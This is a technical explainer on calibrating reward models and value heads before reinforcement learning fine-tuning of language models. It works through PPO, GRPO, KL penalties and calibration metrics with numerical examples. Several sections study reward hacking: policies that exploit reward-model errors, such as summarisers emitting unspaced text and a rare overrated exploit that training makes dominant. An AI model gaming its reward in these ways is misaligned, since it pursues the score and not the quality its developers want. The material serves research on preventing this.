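# Recalibrating reward models and value heads before reinforcement learning begins

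## Reward models, value heads and what calibration means for them

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of AI training that scores a model's outputs and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make language models follow instructions, suit human preferences, and solve math and programming problems. Where no exact checker exists, a second model scores the outputs, because a training run may produce a million or more, too many for people to judge. Many algorithms also train a component that predicts the score before the output is complete.

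Reward models and value heads both produce estimates, which at the start of training can be too high everywhere, too extreme, or on an arbitrary scale. Engineers can often correct these errors with a small labelled sample and without retraining the model, a step called recalibration. Whether this is worth doing before reinforcement learning begins depends first on how training uses the estimates.

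### The training loop

The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. The starting policy is usually a language model that has already learned from human-written examples.

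In each round of training, the policy samples outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each finished output a single score. This score stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the developer wants and which only costly labels or an exact checker can reveal. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each token, which estimates how much better choosing that token turned out than expected. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

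The expected reward comes from the value head, also called the critic, a network output that predicts the final reward from a partial response. In practice it may be a separate network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a short answer that earns a reward of 0.73. The value head predicts 0.45 at the first token and 0.73 by the last, so the advantage, which is the reward minus the prediction, is 0.28 for the first token and zero for the last. If the value head had predicted 0.90 at the first token, the advantage would have been −0.17, and the update would have made a good opening less likely.

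The main algorithm with a value head is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Fine-tuning a language model with it means running four models together, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, point out: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the starting policy. PPO limits how far one batch can move the probability of a token, commonly to about 20 per cent either way. It usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which starts from the one-step surprise

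δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, V is the value head's prediction and γ is a discount factor, usually 1 for language models. The advantage is the sum of this and all later surprises, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step.

The setting of λ determines how much a wrong value head matters. At λ = 1 (with γ = 1), the advantage estimate is the actual return minus the current prediction. A wrong prediction then adds noise that averages out over many samples, because the error does not depend on which token the policy chose. At lower settings, the predictions partly replace the real outcome, and their errors bias the update. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of an early OpenAI summarisation system, used λ = 0.95 on summaries of 53 tokens. At that setting, only about 7 per cent of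 the final score reaches the first token directly, and the rest arrives through the value head.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value head. The policy generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. It subtracts that average from each output's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the output. GRPO omits the value head partly to save memory, since a value network is typically about as large as the policy, and partly because the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. Correcting a value head is therefore irrelevant to GRPO, but correcting the reward model may matter both to GRPO and to the algorithm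 that uses a value head.

Most RLHF systems also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The reward for output y to prompt x becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the current policy, π₀ the starting policy, and β the price of moving. On average the charge equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. The price is in fixed units, so doubling the scale of r has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Lambert notes that many recent pipelines for training reasoning models switch the penalty off.

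### Why a reward score is not a probability

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggle to give consistent ratings as absolute numbers, so they asked labellers to pick the best of several outputs. Most reward models since then have learned from comparisons of this kind, under the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It assumes that output 1 beats output 2 with probability

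P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the labelled pairs, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 imply an 88 per cent preference for the first output, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 may be good on one prompt and poor on another.

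Reward models that differ only in their random seed can rank responses almost equally well but have very different average scores. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons, with four random seeds each. At the middle size, the models ordered 66.9 per cent of validation pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds. Their average score on the validation data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds.

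Passing a single raw score through σ therefore does not give the probability that the output is good. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied σ to the scores of a strong open reward model and got an average of 0.90, but only 47 per cent of the answers were correct. The model had not failed at its task, since the loss does not tie a score of zero to even odds of being correct.

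Some reward models score answers on a probability scale. A developer can train a model on answers labelled correct or incorrect, or ask a language model whether an answer is right and use the probability it assigns to "yes". Either method gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number may not be accurate. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for programming agents, illustrates the danger with answers that score 0.9 but are correct only 60 per cent of the time.

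### What it means for each estimate to be calibrated

When a score represents the probability that an answer is correct, calibration means, for example, that about 80 per cent of all answers scored 0.8 are correct. This depends on the population of answers, so it can stop being true when the prompts or the policy change.

Calibrating a scalar score requires a map from each score to the average true reward of the outputs that receive it. The reward model is calibrated when the number it reports equals that average. In a weaker, pairwise sense, it is calibrated when the sigmoid of the difference between two outputs' scores matches how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Huang and colleagues plotted this for their models and found that accuracy rose with the score difference, but the models still fell short of calibration. They think this is probably because the validation data were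 more varied, with 241 pairings of summary-writing systems against 47 in the training data. A reward model could pass this pairwise test perfectly even if a different arbitrary constant were added to all its scores on each prompt.

A calibrated score can be only as accurate as the labels used to calibrate it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A score calibrated against such labels will reproduce the evaluators' mistakes.

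A value head's prediction of 0.6 is calibrated if the final return averages 0.6 across all the partial outputs that receive that prediction. The return depends on how the current policy will finish the text, so the correct prediction changes as training changes the policy. The return is also based on the reward model's score, usually minus the KL penalty, rather than on true reward, so a value head can be perfectly calibrated to a reward model that is badly wrong.

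### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) traces to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. The diagram groups predictions into bins and plots the average prediction in each bin against the observed frequency. If a predictor is calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between prediction and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases.

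ECE does not measure discrimination, the ability to score better outputs above worse ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering, and it does not depend on the scale of the scores. The Brier score, from 1950, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score is a similar measure for forecasts of a quantity.

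Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are correct. One predictor gives every answer 0.4. Its ECE is zero, since 40 per cent of the answers are correct, but as a reward model it would score every output in a GRPO group the same, and the policy would learn nothing. A second predictor gives 0.9 to fifty answers, of which 35 are correct, and 0.5 to the other fifty, of which 5 are correct. It is badly overconfident but far more useful. The table shows both predictors, and the second one again after the corrections explained in the next paragraphs.

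| Predictor | Score for the better half / the worse half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant base rate | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident, raw | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| After a mean shift | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| After Platt scaling, binning or isotonic regression | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

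The useless predictor has a better raw ECE than the informative one, and even a slightly better raw Brier score. After correction, the informative predictor is well ahead. Its AUROC does not change, because each of these corrections preserves the order of the two groups.

### The basic correction tools

A mean shift adds the same constant to every score so that the average prediction equals the average outcome. Here the average prediction is 0.7 and the average outcome is 0.4, so the shift lowers every score by 0.3. This alone removes two thirds of the ECE.

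Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each prediction by one fitted number. This moves overconfident predictions towards even odds but never to the other side. It can lower a prediction of 0.9 to the correct 0.7, but it can't change a prediction of 0.5, because the log-odds of 0.5 are zero.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two parameters, a slope a and a shift b. The corrected probability is σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) is the log-odds of the raw prediction p. In the example, a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ −2.20 calibrate the predictions for both groups.

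Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the fraction of correct answers in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) describes as histogram binning that also learns the number of bins and their boundaries. *Local Calibration* (2021) groups these two methods with Platt scaling and temperature scaling because all four learn a simple map from old predictions to new ones without changing the model.

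*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, beat more flexible ones on image and document classification, except on one dataset. That ranking probably does not carry over to reward models, because a Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary zero point and temperature scaling cannot shift it. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to a language-model judge and got a slope of 1.04, so nearly all of the correction was a shift.

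### What early pipelines already adjusted

RLHF for language models has included some adjustment of this kind from the start. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs of the starting policy. In their online experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time from a fresh random output layer. Without normalisation, the reward scale could have jumped at every retraining while β stayed fixed. In some runs they also adjusted β automatically to hold the KL divergence near a target, which would compensate for part of any remaining error in scale.

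In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the trained reward model's scores, without rescaling them, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Huang and colleagues did the same, computing the mean score of the reference summaries and building it into the reward model's output layer as a constant. They also describe whitening, which rescales rewards or advantages within each batch. Whitening is applied throughout reinforcement learning, so it does not correct the starting point.

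All of these normalisation methods set a convenient origin or unit. They apply the mean shift and the rescaling without using labels, so they don't compare scores with true reward. After normalisation, a score of +2 still doesn't correspond to any known level of quality.

Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both policy and value. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks and initialized the value network with the reward model's parameters. Their ablation found that separate networks reached higher reward than a shared one, but it did not isolate the effect of this initialization. Huang and colleagues kept the initialization, citing earlier work by Noukhovitch for the claim that it improves the first policy updates.

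Yet such a value head can be badly calibrated, as their own example shows. The reward model learns only from its score at the end-of-text marker, and its outputs at earlier tokens are almost always negative. For one summary, it gives −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end, so a value head copied from it would start out predicting about −5 for a text that will score above zero. This mismatch can cause training failures of its own.

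### Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and the causal question

Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises but the true reward stays the same or falls. Huang and colleagues saw it in two runs of their smallest policy, which had one billion parameters. These runs did better than the others on the measure that PPO was maximising, but GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy ran whole sentences together without spaces. Its KL divergence from the starting policy had reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other, so its output was far outside the range of text used to train the reward model.

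Unsafe exploration occurs when a policy tries harmful or expensive actions during training because the estimates of their value or risk are wrong. The final policy may show no sign of it. A summariser does no harm by sampling a bad summary, but a robot or a software agent with access to live systems can do damage the first time it tries an action that its value head overrates.

Bad calibration at the start could plausibly contribute to both, but correlations will not settle whether it does, because reward models that differ in calibration tend to differ in other ways too. For example, Shum and colleagues examine two reward models, one of which has about a third of the other's calibration error but also an AUROC 0.095 higher. If training on that model goes better, either property could be the reason. The causal question is whether the same run would have ended with a higher true reward, or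 caused less harm on the way, if only the initial calibration of the reward model or value head had been different. The starting policy, the prompts, the random seed and the reward model's ordering of outputs would all stay fixed.

Even a clean comparison needs careful interpretation, because rescaling a reward also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, and a developer could get that part of the benefit by tuning β. For the two failed summarisers, a single increasing correction function would still have scored the unspaced text above every output it already outscored, so at most it could have weakened the incentive to produce that text.

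## What recalibrating a reward can change in the trained policy

It follows algebraically that if training reaches the best policy the reward and the KL penalty allow, recalibration changes that policy only if it changes the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Several standard corrections leave those gaps unchanged or scale them all by the same factor, which a developer could also do by changing β, the weight on the KL penalty. Corrections that merge or reorder scores can change the policy in ways that changing β cannot, and under one demanding condition they are guaranteed not to lower true reward.

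### The policy that training aims for

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For each prompt x, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out for reinforcement learning, and trace the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. The proof is to write r in terms of π*, which turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

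The optimal policy therefore reweights the starting policy, multiplying each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Some papers use β for the inverse quantity, the optimisation pressure, and write exp(βr) instead.

Real training runs may end well before they reach this policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor set β to 0.001, where a score advantage of 0.01 would multiply an output's odds by about 22,000 at the optimum, but they trained for only 100 steps. The formula shows the direction in which the reward changes the policy and where very long training would lead, under assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

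### Shifts, rescaling and wrong rankings

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z(x). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, states the result as a proposition:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp[(r₁ − r₂)/β]

The optimum depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Such a shift may still affect the first updates if the value head predicts scores at a different level. Rescaling every score only changes the effective β.

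ECE reveals little about the trained policy, as the overconfident predictor from the calibration example shows. Suppose its 100 answers all respond to one prompt, the starting policy is equally likely to produce each one, and β is 0.2. As before, 70 per cent of the better half and 10 per cent of the worse half are correct, which makes 40 per cent overall.

| Reward | Scores (better / worse half) | ECE | Share of better half after training | Correct answers after training |
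|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.30 | 88% | 63% |
| Mean shift | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.10 | 88% | 63% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.20 | 73% | 54% |
| Full calibration | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0 | 95% | 67% |
| Raw, with β lowered to 0.133 | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.30 | 95% | 67% |

The mean shift and temperature scaling both lower the expected calibration error (ECE), but the mean shift has no effect on the policy, and temperature scaling makes the policy worse by halving the gap between the scores. Full calibration improves the policy, but so does tuning the KL penalty coefficient β.

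With more than two scores, a nonlinear correction can widen some gaps and narrow others, which no choice of β can reproduce. Platt scaling does this when the reward is a probability. For example, lowering the log-odds by 2.2 turns scores of 0.99 and 0.90 into 0.92 and 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.42. So a correction that is almost purely a shift in log-odds, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted, can still change the incentives.

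GRPO in its original form cancels both shifts and rescaling. Because it standardises the scores within each group, replacing every score r with ar + b, for any positive a, gives the same advantages. If a group contains only two distinct scores, any correction that keeps their order has no effect, because it is equivalent to some ar + b on those two scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division by the standard deviation so that the calibrated reward would enter the update on its own scale. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the same choice for training a judge model. In 78 per cent of the judge's groups, all samples picked the same side, so dividing by a tiny standard deviation would have amplified small calibration differences.

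A strictly increasing correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. It can only weaken or strengthen how much training favours the bad output, as with the unspaced summaries. It has no effect on best-of-n selection, which samples n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, because the same output still scores highest.

In selective answering, the effect of recalibration also depends on the decision rule. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that Platt scaling changed no decisions for any of 88 pairings of model and data source when the rule accepted a fixed top share of answers. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, scaling changed which answers were accepted, and on one source the error rate among accepted answers fell from 7.9 to 5.4 per cent.

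Recalibration also does not add information that the scores lack. *Who Drifted* (2026) fitted corrections from a cheap language-model judge to a stronger one. For helpfulness, the cheap judge simply scored responses too high, and a fitted line with a slope of 0.87 made it a good substitute. For verbosity, the slope was close to zero, so the corrected judge gave nearly every response the average score. Training a policy on that score would hardly change it, which is appropriate when the reward is uninformative but does not improve it.

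### Why a calibrated score keeps its meaning at the optimum

A score level is the set of outputs to which the reward model gives the same score. In the formula for π*, the factor exp(r/β)/Z(x) is the same for every output in a level, so moving from the starting policy to the optimum can change the probability of the whole level but not the relative probabilities of the outputs within it. If 20 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 were wrong under the starting policy, 20 per cent of them are still wrong at the optimum.

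Now suppose that, for this prompt and under the starting policy, the outputs scored s have an average true reward of exactly s, at every level. Because the mix inside the levels does not change, this remains true at the optimum. The policy's average true reward then equals its average score both before and after training. The average score cannot fall, because the starting policy was itself a candidate with a penalty of zero, and the optimum must do at least as well after paying its penalty. So

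(true reward at the optimum) − (true reward at the start) ≥ β · KL(π*‖π₀) ≥ 0

This claim is derived from the formula for π*, and the nearest published results are more general or slightly different. *HappyMap* (2023) credits Kim and colleagues with showing that a predictor calibrated under every reweighting in a class gives good estimates on any new population that one of those reweightings produces. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) contains a similar theorem. For a single prompt, π* reweights outputs by a function of the score alone, so ordinary level-by-level calibration is enough.

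The closest work on this subject is *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). It treats best-of-n and related methods as reweightings of the score's quantiles, and shows that the average of any increasing function of the score rises as selection gets stronger.

That last fact also shows that safety does not require exact calibration. True reward does not fall as long as each higher level is at least as good, on average, as the level below it. According to Khalaf and colleagues, true reward stops improving when its covariance with the score, under the current policy, reaches zero.

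Exact calibration makes every gain in score an equal gain in true reward. This rules out reward hacking, both in the sense used so far and under Laidlaw and colleagues' narrower definition, which counts only a fall below the starting policy's true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts that narrower definition. Calibration also gives the best trade-off between true reward and KL divergence that any function of the score can achieve. No such function can change the mix within a score level, so the best one assigns each level its average true reward. Any further improvement has to come from better discrimination.

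The same reasoning applies to best-of-n with random tie-breaking. An output's chance of being selected depends only on its score, so selection doesn't change the mix of outputs at each score, and the selected output's expected true reward equals its expected score.

This is consistent with the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high, because an estimate can be right on average for each true reward and still be wrong on average for each score. Suppose true rewards and independent errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. An output that scores 2 then has an expected true reward of only 1, by a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of shrinkage for the highest-scoring of several proposed changes to a system.

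Calibrating these scores means halving them, which is equivalent to doubling β and does not change their ranking. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out, if the winner's curse were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the score. Its experiments found that true reward rose and then fell, so correcting for the winner's curse cannot fully solve the problem.

### A rare exploit

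*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model in which a reward model overrates a few rare outputs. A numerical example based on it shows what merging score levels can achieve. In this example, 99 per cent of the starting policy's outputs are ordinary, with a true reward and a score of 0. The other 1 per cent are an exploit, with a true reward of −1 and a score of 1. β is 0.2, so the optimisation pressure is 5.

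| Reward used in training | Score: ordinary / exploit | Exploit's share at the optimum | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 / 1 | 60% | −0.60 |
| Raw score, halved | 0 / 0.5 | 11% | −0.11 |
| After isotonic regression | −0.01 / −0.01 | 1% | −0.01 |
| True reward | 0 / −1 | 0.007% | −0.00007 |

The raw score looks almost calibrated on the starting policy's outputs. It differs from the true reward by only 0.02 on average, because it scores 99 outputs in 100 without error. Training multiplies the exploit's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which makes it the most common behaviour.

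Since isotonic regression cannot reverse the order of the scores, it merges the two levels and gives both the overall average of −0.01. The reward is then flat, so training does not change the policy. The exploit stays at its original rate of 1 per cent, which is no worse than before training, but the labels could have been used to reduce it. Histogram binning can reverse the order, so with enough labels it would give the exploit −1 and match the true reward. With few labels, however, it may also reverse levels that the reward model had ordered correctly.

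Best-of-n follows the same pattern. With raw scores and n = 100, it selects the exploit whenever the exploit appears in the sample, which happens 63 per cent of the time. After isotonic regression, every output ties, and it selects the exploit 1 per cent of the time.

### Too few labels where the scores are highest

The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the average true reward at each score level. High-scoring outputs are rare under the starting policy, so a random sample contains few of them, but the optimal policy produces mostly such outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for a reward model that scrambles the true reward but keeps its overall distribution, assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1. The expected true reward is then an average of the true reward at each score u, with weights proportional to e^(u/β).

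In calculations for several patterns of reward model error, the policy's win rate depended on which outputs the model misranked. When the model reversed the order of the best outputs, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. When it ranked only the top 10 per cent of outputs correctly, the win rate came close to the ideal at moderate divergence.

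Their own remedy was to distinguish better between strong answers, by asking a language model how pairs of them differed and refining the scoring rubrics accordingly. On medical prompts, the trained policy's win rate against a reference model rose from 21.7 per cent with the initial rubrics to 34.4 per cent with the most refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the gain shows closer agreement with that model.

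A sample of 100 labelled outputs from the starting policy would miss the 1 per cent exploit 37 per cent of the time, and would miss an exploit that appears in 1 in 10,000 outputs about 99 per cent of the time. Training on raw scores with β at 0.1 would still raise the rarer exploit to 69 per cent of the policy's output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss from an imperfect correction by a product of two main quantities, scaled by the optimisation pressure. The first is the variance of the remaining error on the labelled population. The second is a coverage factor, the largest ratio between an output's probability in the policies that training might produce and its probability in that population. This factor is 60 for the raw scores in the example. The envelope sampling they propose aims to reduce it by drawing the labels from a different distribution.

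The form of a correction determines how it scores outputs beyond the labelled range. An isotonic fit that holds its last value would score an unseen exploit no higher than the best labelled outputs, while Platt scaling with a positive slope would keep rising with the raw score and reward the exploit most. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression needs more labelled data than Platt scaling to avoid fitting noise.

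### Calibration that holds only on average over prompts

Developers rarely have enough labels to calibrate each prompt separately, so they pool prompts and fit one correction. The scores are then calibrated only across the whole pool, and training can undo this calibration. The normaliser Z(x) is small for hard prompts, where most answers score low. Dividing by it gives a high-scoring answer to a hard prompt a larger boost than an answer with the same score to an easy prompt.

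Suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, that every answer scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and that β is again 0.2. On easy prompts, 80 per cent of answers score 0.8, and 90 per cent of those are correct, compared with 60 per cent of the answers that score 0.2. On hard prompts, only 20 per cent of answers score 0.8, and 40 per cent of those are correct, compared with 10 per cent of the answers that score 0.2. Pooled over all prompts, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80 per cent of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, as are 20 per cent of those that score 0.2.

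At the optimum, the share of answers scored 0.8 rises from 80 to 99 per cent on easy prompts and from 20 to 83 per cent on hard ones. Almost half of the answers scored 0.8 now come from hard prompts, and only 67 per cent of all answers with that score are correct. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but accuracy rises only from 50 to 62 per cent, so about half of the apparent gain is false.

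In a more extreme case, the policy always answers easy prompts correctly and always fails hard ones, with the same scores as before. Pooled calibration is still perfect, but the score now reflects only the difficulty of the prompt. Training raises the score to 0.75 without improving the policy's answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a milder form of this when they trained only on hard problems, where their calibrated reward averaged 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. Calibrating within groups of prompts of similar difficulty is a partial remedy, as the work on multicalibration suggests.

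### Updates that spread to similar outputs

The formula for π* treats the probability of each output as separately adjustable, but in a neural network, an update that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. For example, the answers scored 0.8 might include both careful derivations and confident guesses in polished prose. If the polished style is easier to learn than careful derivation, guesses will make up a growing share of the answers with that score, and 0.8 will become too high for the group as a whole even though the reward model has not changed.

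*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the general problem for predictors that compress their inputs into a summary. When the mix of inputs changes, the outcomes that go with a given summary can change too, even if the relationship between full inputs and outcomes stays the same. A reward score is such a summary, and it omits the prompt's difficulty and the answer's style.

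Best-of-n avoids this failure because it never updates the network, so a fall in true reward is easier to diagnose. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts from a fixed model. They scored the responses with small reward models trained on preferences from a larger reward model, whose scores stood in for the true reward. In some runs with a quarter of the preference labels corrupted, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. With a fixed generator, this can happen only if a higher score goes with a lower average true reward on some prompts. Recalibrating the scores prompt by prompt could remove the fall. During reinforcement learning, true reward can also fall because of drift inside the levels, which a correction fitted beforehand cannot prevent.

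### Whether calibration removes bias from the policy gradient

Shum and colleagues give a different theoretical reason to want a calibrated reward. Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let g = ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes output y more likely. Training on the reward model's score r moves the parameters along the average of r·g, while training on c would move them along the average of c·g. They argue in an appendix that if r is calibrated, the two averages are equal, so the reward model introduces no systematic bias.

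That conclusion needs a further assumption. Separating the outputs by score level gives

E[c·g] = E[r·g] + E[Cov(c, g | r)]

The last term is the covariance between correctness and gradient direction among outputs with the same score, averaged over score levels. It is zero if correctness and gradient direction are uncorrelated within each level, but calibration does not ensure this. Calibration only ensures that the part of the gradient that moves probability between levels is correct. The constant predictor from the calibration example has zero ECE, but its expected gradient is also zero because g averages to zero under the policy, whereas the true labels would normally give a useful direction.

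The appendix also links a high ECE to a large distortion of the gradient, but a reward that is 0.3 too high everywhere has an ECE of 0.3 and does not distort the gradient in expectation, again because g averages to zero. The further claim that miscalibration always increases the variance of the gradient is false, because scores equal to half the true success rate cut the variance to a quarter. The argument therefore does not establish that better calibration stabilises training, so the evidence for that has to come from the paper's training runs.

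### Errors with heavy tails

The optimum exists only if Z(x) is finite. It is infinite when the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true reward plus an error and prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

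Their construction sets a threshold t and raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those outputs contribute at least c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the true reward is light-tailed, a divergence this small barely changes its average. The measured reward can then be enormous, with a tiny KL penalty and almost no improvement in the true reward.

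Kwa and colleagues prove a more favorable result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only outputs of middling quality have any error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, and true reward stays bounded however high the score.

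The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though results for one reward model on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence but only about 0.02 to the average reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the researchers think that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true reward.

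Recalibration can remove the heavy tail if true reward is bounded, because the average true reward at each level is then bounded too. If reward runs from 0 to 1, training to the optimum can multiply an output's probability by at most e^(1/β). With β at 0.2, an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million stays below 0.015 per cent. With β at 0.001, the limit is too large to protect against it.

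Merely squeezing raw scores into a fixed range, for instance with σ, gives the same limit but keeps every ranking error. It can also do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If a developer clipped its profits, the agent would lose its incentive to attend to huge gains and losses. Calibrating the extreme scores avoids both problems in principle, but it requires labels for outputs that the starting policy almost never produces.

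## Training runs that compare well and badly calibrated reward models

In the published comparisons closest to this question, policies trained on better calibrated reward models performed better. Those reward models also ranked outputs better, so the comparisons do not show that calibration was the reason. The experiments do show that a correction based on labels for ordinary outputs of the starting policy can miss the errors that the policy later learns to exploit.

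### Two reward models for programming agents

Shum and colleagues trained reward models to read the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a software issue and answer YES or NO to whether it succeeded. The training labels came from unit tests. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

The two early versions mentioned earlier, A and B, looked equally good at choosing among finished attempts. Picking the highest-scoring attempt raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 points with B. But the policy trained with A as its reward improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. A was better calibrated, with about a third of B's ECE, and its AUROC was 0.095 higher.

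Ranking errors alone could explain the difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that selection depends only on the top of the ranking, whereas training averages over a group of samples. A reward model that often misorders the weaker samples does little harm when it is used only to pick the best one, but it gives wrong signals throughout training.

A and B also came from different training data, as did the reward models in a later comparison:

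| Reward model | Labelled attempts | Solved : unsolved | Agents that made the attempts | Task collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2:1 | Several | Several |
| B | 20,000 | 1:4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | One |
| SWE-RM, the final model | About 100,000 | 2:1 | Several | Several |
| "Poorly calibrated" model | 5,000 | 1:2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | One |

In the later comparison, the policy trained on SWE-RM's scores alone solved 20.4 per cent of the issues in SWE-Bench Live (Lite), against 12.0 per cent for the policy trained on the poorly calibrated model. On Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, they scored 31.3 and 15.0 per cent. These large differences may not be due to calibration alone, because Shum and colleagues report that the weaker reward model also had a lower AUROC, and it was trained on a twentieth of the data.

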